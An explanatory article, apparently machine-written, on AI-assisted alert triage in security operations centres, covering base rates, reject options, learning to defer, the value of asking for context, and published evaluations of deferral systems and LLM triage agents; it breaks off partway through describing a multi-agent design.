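# Human-in-the-loop alert triage in security operations centres: AI classifiers that ask for context before deciding

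## What is alert triage, and what does a request for context add to it?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Its detection tools raise an alert, a short record, whenever activity matches a rule or looks unusual. Alert triage is the first decision about an alert, whether to dismiss it as benign or escalate it for investigation. Hubbard, who writes for the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organisation, places triage in the middle of a SOC's work, after collecting data and detecting threats, and before investigating serious alerts and responding to real attacks. Software has long done most of the collecting and detecting. AI systems now also do part of the triage, and some can request missing information from a database or a person before labelling an alert.

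### One alert, from rule to closure

Suppose a file server starts AnyDesk, a program that lets someone operate the machine remotely, at 2:40 in the morning. Helpdesks use such programs every day, but intruders also install them to keep control of a computer they have broken into. The software company Elastic publishes a detection rule for this event, *First Time Seen Remote Monitoring and Management Tool*. Every five minutes, the rule searches recent Windows records for a program whose name or digital signature appears on a list of remote-administration tools. It raises an alert if that program has not run on that machine in the past seven days. The alert goes into the SIEM (security information and event management system), the searchable store of the organisation's logs and alerts.

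At this point the analyst knows that one program started on one server under one account, but the alert doesn't show who was at the other end or whether anybody had approved the session. Finding out takes context, meaning information beyond the alert itself that bears on its label, and this is kept in several places. The SIEM has the earlier logins, which show which account opened the session, from where, and whether it had ever done so at night. Endpoint records, usually also in the SIEM, show which program launched AnyDesk. A software-deployment service would be reassuring, but a web browser would not. The IT department's ticket system has the change ticket, if somebody planned the work. An asset inventory lists the server's owner, but only the owner can confirm having asked for remote help.

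Elastic says the analyst should close this alert only when the machine, account, program, signer and time all match a validated change record or the owner's verified confirmation, and should escalate mixed or incomplete cases. Logs can make the event look more or less suspicious, but only a ticket or a person can confirm that it was permitted. Elastic also warns that finding no related alerts "does not prove benign". For example, if a ticket schedules maintenance on this server between two and four o'clock and names both AnyDesk and the account, the analyst can check the details and dismiss the alert if they match. If the ticket names a different server, the analyst should escalate the alert.

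Sometimes the fact needed to decide an alert is not recorded anywhere the SOC could find it. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, quote an analyst who saw a flood of unfamiliar network traffic and learned nothing from the networking team at the next desks. Someone had deployed a new security tool without telling the SOC. Another participant, whose company monitors other firms' networks, described asking a customer whether they had changed a server that had gone quiet, which the customer had to go and check.

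How much of this looking-up do analysts really do? Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, listened to five junior analysts at a commercial SOC think aloud through 400 investigations. The researchers had replayed ten attacks into the SOC's sensors and mixed the resulting 22 alerts with 178 harmless ones from its real traffic, and two analysts examined each alert. The study sorts context into four kinds:

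- relevance indicators, which show whether the alert matters to this SOC at all, given the rule and the customer;
- additional alerts, either earlier firings of the same rule or other alerts around the same time;
- contextual information in a narrow sense, meaning the behaviour of the internal machine involved;
- attack evidence, such as the type of attack, the reputation of the outside address and any sign of success.

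The analysts looked at the internal machine's behaviour in 97% of investigations, almost always through the SIEM. They gathered each of the other kinds of information only about half the time. For attack evidence, they often went outside the SIEM to public services such as VirusTotal. For additional alerts, they often relied on memory. In 22% of investigations they recalled that an alert of this sort was common, and only one analyst ever searched to see how often it had fired. The typical investigation took four actions, or eight when the alert came from a real attack. The analysts were interns with about three months' experience at one SOC, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere, but interns like them do the first sorting at that SOC and at its regional competitors.

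### Why a dismissal matters more than an escalation

In many SOCs, tier-1 analysts triage alerts, tier-2 analysts investigate what tier 1 escalates, and tier-3 analysts hunt for hidden intruders and do forensic work. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, describe the tier-1 decision as a choice between closing and escalating, and point out that a closed alert may receive no further review. A second person can correct a mistaken escalation but may never see a real attack that tier 1 dismissed. The SOC discovers a wrong dismissal only if the attack surfaces some other way, so it learns less from these errors, and its records will tend to overstate the accuracy of whoever dismisses alerts.

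Missed attacks and false alarms also differ in how much harm they do. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that respond to security incidents, treats a missed attack as the worse error because the attacker remains free to steal data or move to other machines, while a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but does no direct security harm. That is true of a single false alarm, but people who receive many of them stop paying attention to alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of credit-card data from the American retailer Target, in which a detection tool caught the malware and the SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm, but the SOC in Minneapolis ignored it.

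### Error measures and the base rate

The example below uses invented counts to define every measure. A classifier, human or machine, has triaged 10,000 alerts, 10 of which came from real attacks.

| | Real attack | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 9 | 500 | 509 |
| Dismissed | 1 | 9,490 | 9,491 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of alerts that are real attacks: 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The false-negative rate is the share of real attacks that the classifier dismisses, here 1 in 10. A false positive is a benign event that the classifier labels as an attack. There are 500 among the 9,990 benign alerts, a false-positive rate of 5%. The investigation load is the share of all alerts that go to an analyst, here 5.1%. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks: 9 out of 509, or 1.8%.

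A classifier that catches nine attacks in ten and clears 95% of benign alerts sounds good, yet 98 of every 100 alerts it escalates are false alarms. The reason is the size of the benign column. Write b for the base rate, m for the false-negative rate and f for the false-positive rate. Then

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is even smaller than b. For half of the escalated alerts in the table to be real, the classifier could wrongly escalate only 9 of the 9,990 benign ones, fewer than one in a thousand. *SIR-Bench* puts the share of benign alerts that tier-2 analysts correctly reject at 70–80%. If that figure is right, people fall far short of this standard too. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because a rule that dismissed every alert would be right 99.9% of the time, while the classifier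 in the table is right 95% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies one step earlier, when a detector sorts billions of events into alerts and non-alerts. Stefan Axelsson worked it out for intrusion detection more than two decades ago, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among the main causes of alert fatigue. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), false-positive percentages fell about tenfold in the nearly twenty years after Axelsson's paper, but the volume of data grew by much more.

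The best measurement of a real base rate comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the nine-member SOC of an American supercomputing centre. The SOC's network monitor raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts belonged to successful attacks, and at least 27% recorded failed attempts. Another 49% were benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate business reason. The researchers call the data biased, since a research network open to outsiders is unlike a company's. They also found that network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks they examined. A false-negative rate for triage omits such attacks because it counts only attacks that raised an alert.

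Context is mainly useful for benign triggers, such as an alert on AnyDesk use that is covered by a valid change ticket. The alert would look the same without the ticket, so the two cases cannot be separated from the alert alone. Narrower rules would help, although practitioners believe that general ones widen coverage. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules matching a general characteristic of malicious behaviour cause significantly more work for analysts. Benign triggers also help explain the phrase "99% false positives", which comes from one of the 21 SOC practitioners interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues. The researchers attributed most of that 99% to benign triggers and warned against treating it as a measurement of how badly the tools perform.

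The share of alerts that count as attacks depends heavily on whether failed attempts are included. Tsegai and colleagues built a test set of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related, a base rate of 18%. But 220 of those 225 record an intruder listing a web server's directories or scanning its WordPress site for weaknesses. The SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied tells its tier-1 analysts to dismiss failed attempts on internet-facing machines, so it might well close many of the same alerts. If a classifier caught every attack and wrongly escalated 1% of benign alerts, about 96% of its escalations on the test set would be real attacks. At the supercomputing centre, the figure would be 1% if only successful attacks counted, and about 97% if failed attempts counted too. Precision or investigation load in one of these settings is therefore a poor guide to another, and any result for an AI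 triage system should be reported with its base rate and its definition of an attack.

### How many alerts, and how much AI

Published alert volumes differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because people count alerts at different points in the chain. The supercomputing centre's figures are for raw network alerts. At the SOC described in *SherAgent* (2026), tools raised thousands of raw alerts a day in December 2025, and filtering left hundreds that needed manual work. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, reports a median of roughly 100 a day, from a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners that ViB ran for the vendor Prophet Security. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, a SANS paper sponsored by the company TandemTrace, says enterprises face upwards of 3,000 a day. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* gives no volume, and *From Hype to ROI* (2026) concludes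 that no standard benchmark exists.

Even by modest estimates, 4,500 alerts at ten minutes each take 750 hours, which is how SANS arrives at nearly 94 full-time analysts for a mid-sized organisation. SOCs do not have that many analysts, so they leave many alerts unexamined. In a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI, which Kelly (2026) describes in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, 55% of alerts went uninvestigated and only 2% of organisations said they fully investigated every one. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports a similar result from a Ponemon Institute study that the vendor Crogl commissioned. Both vendors sell AI for this work and gain from a large backlog, but if their figures are even roughly right, the alternative to AI triage is often no triage, which is much easier to improve on than the work of a careful analyst.

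The best source on AI adoption is *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), for which SANS surveyed 444 people who work in security monitoring or operations. The security company Horizon3ai sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools, 36% within a defined workflow and 43% outside one. The 36% is close to the figures in the vendor surveys, where 39% of Dropzone AI's respondents have AI in full production and 40% of Prophet Security's run it in their SOC.

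Security professionals use AI more than they trust it. In a separate SANS survey on AI, conducted in 2026 with 536 IT and security professionals, 63% saw significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, and two-thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, as Help Net Security reports in *The best defense against AI attacks*. Practitioners were comfortable letting AI classify threats but far less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack was real. In the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), 73% of respondents named false alarms as a main challenge in detecting threats, up from 64% a year earlier.

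Crowley's question covers every AI or machine-learning tool, so the 79% includes both an analyst who pastes a log into a chatbot and a SOC whose software closes alerts without human involvement.

### Four designs

Writers often use "human in the loop" for several ways of dividing the work without distinguishing between them. These designs differ in who finds the missing fact and who labels the alert, and the AnyDesk alert can illustrate the differences.

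An AI that doesn't ask for context dismisses or escalates an alert without checking whether a ticket exists for the activity. When legitimate activity triggers an alert, the AI can only rely on the outcomes of similar past alerts. This works well until an intruder uses the same tool as the helpdesk.

Under deferral, the AI hands the whole decision to a person. It is too uncertain about the night-time session, so it puts the alert in the analyst's queue. The analyst then checks the logins, the ticket and the owner, and labels the alert. Kersten and colleagues describe this as the usual role of human analysts, who get the alerts that software cannot classify or classifies with too little certainty to trust. The analyst does a full investigation even if the AI was missing only one fact.

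With a context request, the AI asks a person for a missing fact, then labels the alert itself. For example, it might ask whether a change ticket covers AnyDesk on this server tonight. The design is appealing because answering one question should take a person less time than investigating a case, provided the AI has a sensible rule for when to ask. Its weakness is that the AI still makes the final decision, so a wrong answer, or a right answer that the AI misreads, can lead to a dismissal that nobody reviews.

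The remaining design is suggestion, in which the tool points the analyst to the facts worth checking, and the analyst looks them up and decides. Kersten and colleagues built a simple version without AI. It adds four tabs to the SIEM screen, one for each kind of context, fills in the easy items and offers ready-made searches for some of the others. Because it proposes no label, it leaves less room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. An analyst may still skip whatever the tabs leave out.

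Context requests also vary by who or what answers them, and a result for one respondent does not carry over to another. Most of the systems that researchers have tested send their requests to a log store. Tsegai and colleagues compared AI agents built around a large language model, each of which starts from one alert and chooses its own searches in a SIEM. An agent can search a log store at any hour and as often as it needs to, but it cannot find what nobody logged, and an empty result shows only that one particular search found nothing.

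Another agent can also answer the request for context. In the system that Tsegai and colleagues designed, no person answers requests at any stage. One agent proposes a label, a second challenges it, and a third, the Judge, either decides the case or specifies what evidence is still missing and sends it back for another round of searches.

An analyst can supply facts missing from the logs, such as that this customer runs outdated software on purpose or that this alert fires every time a certain backup runs. The employee who owns the server or holds the account may be the only person who knows whether the session was expected. But that employee may have let the intruder in by falling for a fake support call, or the intruder may have taken over the account and could be writing the reply. Elastic therefore accepts the owner's word only after the analyst has verified it.

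## When should a classifier ask before it decides?

Answering a question about a change ticket takes somebody's time, and the answer may not change the decision. A classifier should therefore ask only when the expected improvement in its decision justifies that time. Researchers arrived at this rule gradually. They first studied classifiers that decline to label doubtful cases, then considered how well the people who receive those cases judge them, and later quantified the effort of obtaining each missing fact.

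### Thresholds and refusals

A classifier usually gives each alert a probability p of being an attack, and somebody has to choose the probability at which it escalates. Fifty per cent looks natural, but it is the right choice only if a missed attack and a false alarm do equal harm. If a miss costs M and a needless escalation costs E, dismissing the alert costs pM on average and escalating it costs (1 − p)E. Escalating is cheaper when

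p > E / (E + M)

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, assume that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the probability threshold for flagging an attack at 9.1%. They tested this threshold on UNSW-NB15, a public set of labelled network traffic, treating each record as an alert. With a threshold of 50%, one of their two classifiers missed 27,400 attacks and raised 12,034 false alarms. After they lowered the threshold to 9.1% and corrected the classifier's probabilities, it missed 77 attacks and raised 18,007 false alarms. The other classifier's misses fell from 23,693 to 2,286. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. It also involved no analysts. The three "interfaces" the paper compares are thresholds that software applied to the data, and a study with 40 participants is still only planned.

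A classifier with a threshold must label every alert, but a reject option lets it decline to label a case. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* traces the cost-based version to a 1970 paper by Chow. In its simplest form, a wrong label carries a loss of 1 and a refusal a loss of c. If a classifier is 85% confident in its best label, giving that label has an expected loss of 0.15, so the classifier should refuse if c is 0.1. As Mozannar and Sontag (2020) summarise the general rule in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, the classifier should label a case only if its confidence is at least 1 − c.

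When one kind of error does more harm than the other, designers can use two thresholds. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) describe this option in *Predict Responsibly*. The classifier dismisses alerts that score below the lower threshold, escalates those that score above the upper one and passes the rest to a person.

The alerts that deserve a second look are those near the 9.1% threshold, where a small error in the probability would change the decision. Chowdhury and Tanvir instead call an alert highly uncertain if its probability is between 45% and 55%. They add a safety rule that escalates such alerts even when they fall below the threshold, but the rule never has any effect because every alert in that range is already above 9.1%.

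### Deferring to a person who also makes mistakes

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every refusal, as though the person who takes over were equally good at every case. Madras and colleagues give the example of a melanoma detector that does badly on melanomas without pigment. A reject option would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain guess. They therefore proposed learning to defer, in which the model learns from a person's past decisions which cases that person handles well and which badly. They proved that the method reduces to the ordinary reject option when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

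Mozannar and Sontag give the exact rule for the simplest setting, where all errors are equally bad and deferring has no penalty. The classifier should defer when the expert's chance of being right about a case is at least as high as the classifier's confidence in its best label. If the classifier is 80% confident, it should keep an alert when the analyst gets 70% of such alerts right and hand it over when the analyst gets 90% right. The expert may have information the classifier lacks, such as records in the ticket system, but applying the rule only requires an estimate of how often the expert is right.

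One way to decide when to defer is to train a classifier, estimate the expert's accuracy separately and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show that this can fail when the classifier is too simple to fit all the data. In their example, the cases form two groups, and the expert labels the larger one perfectly. A classifier trained by itself fits a compromise between the groups and does badly on both. Training it to handle only the smaller group would work better, because the expert can handle the larger one. Their method achieves this by adding "defer" to the possible labels and training the classifier and the deferral rule together. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that training on the 2020 objective may not find a perfect combination of classifier and deferral rule even when one is available.

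An analyst's accuracy changes during a shift, which is a harder problem for a SOC. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most earlier methods assume fixed reliability, although fatigue and cognitive biases make human performance rise and fall. Their system estimates the expert's current reliability from recent right and wrong decisions. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models accuracy as a curve that rises as the person warms up and falls as work accumulates. In that model, each deferral also affects how well the person will judge later cases.

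### What one answer is worth

A classifier can request missing information one piece at a time instead of deferring the whole case, an approach researchers call active feature acquisition. *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies* (Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani, 2025) gives medical testing as a typical use. Ordering every test for every patient is expensive and may delay treatment, so the system picks one test, looks at the result, and then either picks another or makes its prediction. The first result can determine what to look at next. In a SOC, the classifier might find a server's owner in the asset inventory and then ask that person about the server.

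For an alert, the cost of the best decision available now is the smaller of pM and (1 − p)E. Each possible answer would change p, and with it the cost of the best decision. The classifier should ask if

(cost of the best decision now) − (average cost of the best decision after the answer) > cost of the question

Decision theorists call the left-hand side the value of information, and Aronsson and colleagues connect it to work by Lindley and Howard in the 1950s and 1960s.

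We can return to the AnyDesk alert, using invented numbers. The classifier estimates a 2% chance of an attack. Measured in analyst minutes, the loss is 1,000 for a missed attack, 30 for a needless escalation and 2 for a question. Most of the 1,000 is damage converted into minutes, not time anyone works. The expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 minutes for dismissing the alert and 0.98 × 30 = 29.4 minutes for escalating it, so without more information the classifier should dismiss it.

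Now suppose the classifier first asks, "Was this change planned?", and the answer is "yes" for 90% of benign alerts and 10% of attacks. Among 1,000 such alerts, 980 are benign and 20 are attacks. The "yes" group contains 882 benign alerts and 2 attacks, a 0.2% chance of attack, and the classifier dismisses them. The "no" group contains 98 benign alerts and 18 attacks, a 15.5% chance, and the classifier escalates them. The 1,000 questions take 2,000 minutes, the two missed attacks add another 2,000, and the 98 needless escalations add 2,940, for a total of 6,940 minutes, or 6.94 per alert.

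The result depends heavily on how often an attack gets a "yes". This can happen because intruders strike during planned maintenance or because the person answering says "yes" out of habit. If 80% of attacks get a "yes", the classifier dismisses 16 of the 20 attacks and the cost rises to 20.94, so dismissing without asking would be better.

| Policy | Cost per alert (minutes) | Attacks missed per 1,000 alerts | Benign alerts escalated per 1,000 |
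|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss all | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Escalate all | 29.4 | 0 | 980 |
| Ask; 10% of attacks draw "yes" | 6.94 | 2 | 98 |
| Ask; 80% of attacks draw "yes" | 20.94 | 16 | 98 |

Asking the question is worth the two minutes it takes only below the break-even point of about 75%, because above that the answer is too unreliable to justify the time.

Whether to ask also depends on the starting probability of an attack. With the more reliable answers, asking loses the fewest minutes on average when that probability is between about 0.6% and 20%. At the 0.1% base rate in the earlier table of 10,000 alerts, dismissing an alert loses one minute on average, which is less than asking does. A classifier that asked about every alert would waste most of its questions, so it needs to pick out the riskier alerts first. At 50%, where it is least sure of the label, it should escalate without asking,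 because even a "yes" would leave a 10% chance of attack.

This also shows why reducing uncertainty is the wrong goal for triage. A question has value only if at least one possible answer would change the decision. Many feature-acquisition methods instead choose the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the label the most, after subtracting a penalty for asking it. Such a method could choose a question whose answer would move the probability that an alert is malicious from 40% to either 20% or 90%, even when the classifier should escalate at all three probabilities.

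The formula considers only the next question, so it can miss two facts that are decisive together but useless separately. For example, a login record shows which account opened the AnyDesk session, and a ticket shows which account had permission to. The classifier has to compare the two names to learn much from either, so a rule that values each fact by itself may request neither. Planning further ahead solves this, but the number of combinations grows so quickly that Aronsson and colleagues consider exact planning feasible only for very small or specially structured problems. Most methods use an approximation, and looking one step ahead often works well.

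Two further assumptions fit a SOC badly. Most of these methods train on past cases in which every feature is known, but a SOC has no record of answers to questions nobody asked. The theory also assumes that looking something up doesn't change the case, but a message to a hijacked account may warn the intruder.

### What breaks the rule

The calculation depends on the 2% estimate being accurate. Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a badly calibrated classifier assigns a 0.2% probability of attack to alerts that are really attacks 2% of the time. It then calculates that dismissing an alert loses 2 minutes on average, so a two-minute question can't save more time than it takes. It dismisses the alert without asking, although the true average loss is still 20 minutes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*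 (2000) shows the same weakness in Chow's rule, which no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy.

Chowdhury and Tanvir use standard methods to adjust a classifier's probabilities to match observed frequencies. This adjustment matters most for triage when probabilities are low, but it is also difficult there because attacks are rare and a SOC seldom checks the alerts it dismisses. Among 500 alerts that each have a true attack probability of 0.2%, a SOC would expect one attack.

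A classifier fails more dangerously on new kinds of attack, because it can be confidently wrong about something it has never seen. In *A²C*, Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on five types of attack from KDDCup99, a 1999 network dataset. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, was 99.5% on those five types and fell to 33.4% when they added 17 others. The network had no labels for the added types, so it was bound to get them wrong, and mistaking one attack for another is less serious than dismissing it.

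*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse example. One of its comparison systems accepts a priority when at least three of four classifiers agree on it, and otherwise defers to a simulated analyst who is always right. On CICIDS2017, another public dataset of network traffic, this system labelled 21 critical alerts as normal. Because the simulated analyst never errs, at least three classifiers must have agreed on the wrong label for each of these alerts, so a rule of asking only in cases of doubt would not have prompted a question about any of them.

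Nobody knows in advance how much loss a missed attack will cause, so that figure is a guess too, though the rule tolerates a fair amount of error in it. In the worked example with reliable answers, asking is the best choice when the loss from a miss is equivalent to between about 275 and 12,200 minutes of work. Below that range, the classifier should dismiss the alert, and above it, the classifier should escalate without asking. The upper limit is only about 200 hours, and a serious breach could easily exceed that. A SOC that applied the rule with such a large loss would investigate every alert with a 2% chance of being an attack, which it may not have the staff to do.

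The burden of asking is easier to estimate, but the two-minute figure leaves out the interruption to the person answering and the time an intruder gains while the classifier waits. In the example, asking would still be worthwhile if it took up to 15 minutes.

### A²C: decide, defer or explore together

Researchers at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, have built two systems that apply these ideas to security alerts. The earlier one, A²C, has three stages. In the first, a component called the rejector compares each case with the classifier's training data and passes familiar ones to the classifier to label. In the second, it defers unfamiliar cases to a human expert, along with the reason for the rejection and the classifier's probabilities. If the expert still can't decide, the third stage lets them explore the case with an AI "collaborator", which provides further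 analysis on request and suggests next steps until the expert reaches a decision.

In A²C, requests for information go mostly from the person to the machine. It is therefore a deferral system with an added assistant, and its classifier never asks anyone a question before deciding.

Tariq and colleagues tested the method on KDDCup99 and three sets of images. They simulated each expert as a list of the attack types it could recognise. On KDDCup99, the classifier alone scored 33.4%, and deferring to the most knowledgeable simulated expert raised this only to 35.2%. That expert recognised ten additional attack types, but these accounted for just 5,012 cases, while the seven types that neither the expert nor the classifier knew accounted for 107,474. Deferring to an expert who knew only those ten types lowered the score to 32.8%.

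The researchers chose by hand what share of the hard cases the team would solve through joint exploration. With shares of 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%, the scores were 65.7%, 81.0%, 90.1% and 96.2%, so the improvement was directly proportional to the share they chose. The experiment shows how much joint exploration would help if it worked, but gives no evidence on whether it does.

A second experiment was meant to supply that evidence. In it, the language model GPT-4 played four personas: three analysts with different amounts of experience and a collaborator called SentinelBot. They discussed one example of each of the seven unknown attack types. A correct answer scored one point and a recommendation of caution scored half a point. The personas scored between 29% and 43% with the least background knowledge and between 57% and 86% with the most. These percentages come from seven cases, all of them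 attacks, so a persona that always answered "intrusion" would have scored 100%.

No person took part in either experiment. The KDDCup99 tests of the full system also left out normal traffic, on the assumption that an earlier detector had already removed it. These tests therefore can't show how many benign alerts A²C would escalate, which is most of what a SOC would want to know.

### Learning from the analyst's corrections

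An analyst's answer can also improve later decisions. Active learning does this by requesting labels for the cases that would improve a model most. *PACT* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) adds active learning to an alert screener already in use, without changing the screener's own model. A survey of the field by Ndichu and colleagues lists a 2022 system by Kim and Dán that tripled label efficiency, though only in simulation. Systems can also learn from analysts which context to look up.

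The second Data61 system, by Jalalvand and colleagues, learns when to defer. Four combined classifiers give each alert one of five priorities, from normal to critical. The system then checks whether the analyst has already judged a matching alert and, if so, reuses that verdict. For each remaining alert, a reinforcement-learning agent (a program that learns from rewards) either accepts the classifiers' priority or defers to the analyst. The analyst's verdict becomes the final priority and determines the reward.

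The agent loses 5 points when it defers an alert that the classifiers had right. It gains between 1 and 9 points for deferring one they had wrong, with the most for critical alerts, and gets nothing when it doesn't defer. If each alert is considered separately, deferral is worthwhile only if the chance that the alert is a mislabelled critical one is above 5/14, or about 36%. With the costs in the worked example, escalation is worthwhile once that chance reaches 2.9%. The researchers did not tune these rewards and note that users can change them, which a SOC concerned mainly about missed attacks would have to do.

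The simulation covered 12 weeks of work, with about 400 alerts an hour and one analyst who had 48 minutes of each hour for reviews. A review took from 1 minute for a normal alert to 4.5 minutes for a critical one. The fixed-threshold system used for comparison is the one described above, in which three of the four classifiers must agree.

| | UNSW-NB15 | CICIDS2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that were attacks | about 11% | about 20% |
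| Accuracy on critical alerts, classifiers alone | 84% | 62% |
| Accuracy on critical alerts, fixed threshold (processed alerts) | 86% | 60% |
| Accuracy on critical alerts, learned deferral (processed alerts) | 98% | 100% |
| Share of critical alerts that learned deferral processed | 99.7% | 63% |

The perfect score on CICIDS2017 covers only the alerts that the agent had time to consider. The analyst's hours ran out before 90% of all alerts, and 37% of the critical ones, reached the deferral step, so those alerts kept the priority the classifiers had given them. Accuracy on critical alerts is roughly 86% when they are included. This is still a large improvement on 62%, and it came from using the analyst's limited time on the more severe alerts.

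On UNSW-NB15 the classifiers recognised every normal alert correctly, so the researchers didn't send those to the agent. This left it far fewer alerts to consider, an advantage no real SOC has. The agent's deferrals fell from 16 an hour in the first 500 hours to 10 in the last 500, which the paper presents as a 37% cut in workload relative to the agent's own early performance. The fixed threshold deferred far fewer alerts on this dataset but made more mistakes.

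No human took part in this study either. The dataset's correct labels stood in for the analyst, so the answers were always right and unaffected by fatigue. The researchers acknowledge that a real analyst's error would go into the store of past verdicts, where the system cannot correct it.

Even a correct verdict can cause trouble there, because the system matches alerts by their recorded features, which don't include change tickets. If an analyst approves the helpdesk's AnyDesk session on Monday, and an intruder's session on Thursday produces an alert with the same features, the system will reuse Monday's verdict without asking anyone.

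## What happens when the classifier gathers the context itself or through other agents?

Searching the SOC's own logs takes seconds and interrupts nobody, so the rule for when to ask would allow many searches. The hard part is then choosing what to search for and interpreting the results. In the studies discussed here, software requested the context, supplied it and drew the conclusion, all without an analyst.

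### Five agents and a live SIEM

Tsegai and colleagues compared their search agents on ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark they built. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a public dataset through a working SIEM, which raised alerts on both the attack and the routine traffic. An agent can list other alerts by rule, machine and time. It can also search for a user or network address, count events, look for unusual patterns and identify a machine. It then escalates or dismisses the alert, and the researchers compare its decision with a hidden label.

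The study ran five common ways of organising such an agent on a test set of 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related. All five used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that is now several generations old.

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and decides in one pass.
- ReAct makes up to five searches, using each result to choose the next.
- Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority decision.
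- Self-Refine investigates, criticises its own decision and revises it.
- Chain-of-Verification writes questions to check its own decision, answers them and revises it.

The simplest approach did best, but it still missed 91 attack alerts (40.4%). Its F1 score implies that it wrongly escalated only one benign alert. Chain-of-Verification missed 70.2% of the attack alerts while processing more than six times as much text. Self-Consistency sent analysts the fewest alerts, 8.5% of the total, but missed 54.2% of the attack alerts, so a SOC that chose the system with the lowest investigation load would have missed more attacks than with the simplest approach.

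The evidence was usually available, since at least one of the five agents caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%). A SOC that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would have caught those 199, but would also have raised 143 false alarms. Whether an agent caught a particular attack depended a good deal on how it happened to investigate.

### Why the agents dismissed attacks

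ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches retrieved no records, and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. The agents were treating an empty search as a sign that the alert was benign, the mistake Elastic warns analysts about.

A search can find nothing because it is too narrow. An intruder listing a web server's directories may request each URL only once, so an agent that searches for that exact URL will find nothing beyond the alert it started with. A search for the intruder's IP address might find all the requests.

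When an agent searched for context and found nothing, the empty result was no evidence that the alert was harmless. Across the five approaches, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after retrieving nothing, and 211 of them (18.4%) were attack-related. Attack alerts make up 18.0% of the whole test set, so an alert dismissed after an empty search was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random.

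This habit is hard to notice from results alone because the other 937 dismissals were correct, and it would be even harder to notice at a lower base rate.

Searching for longer didn't help ReAct. It escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty and 11.9% after two empty results. The empty results may not have caused the dismissals, since some alerts may be harder to investigate. But on the 120 attack alerts for which both systems retrieved records, they escalated similar numbers, 79 for ReAct and 85 for Direct-Prompt. ReAct did worse overall largely because it more often retrieved no records.

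Asking an agent to check its own work introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions at the review stage, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 and introducing 132. The two reviews erred in different directions. Self-Refine's false alarms rose from 8 to 65, whereas the number of attack alerts that Chain-of-Verification caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of its 95 reversals, Self-Refine had retrieved no new record, so it was reinterpreting evidence it already had.

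An agent should investigate harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, since nobody may look at a dismissed alert again, but these agents did not. They ran between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many searches before a dismissal as before an escalation, and four of the five approaches had fewer successful searches before dismissing. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. The difference in successful searches is weaker evidence than the total number of searches, because a web scan leaves many records and an agent investigating one will tend to find more for the same effort.

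### AIDA: a proposal, a challenge and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed a multi-agent system, AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), to prevent these errors. It divides the work among four components that share a ledger, where they can add entries but not delete them.

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests a search. The Executor, ordinary software with no language model, runs the search and notes in the ledger whether it found records, found none or failed. The Strategist can make up to five requests in a round.
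2. The Strategist proposes a label, cites the ledger entries that support it and states its confidence.
3. The Adversary receives the proposal and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It cannot search. It can point to evidence that contradicts the proposal or name something that is missing.
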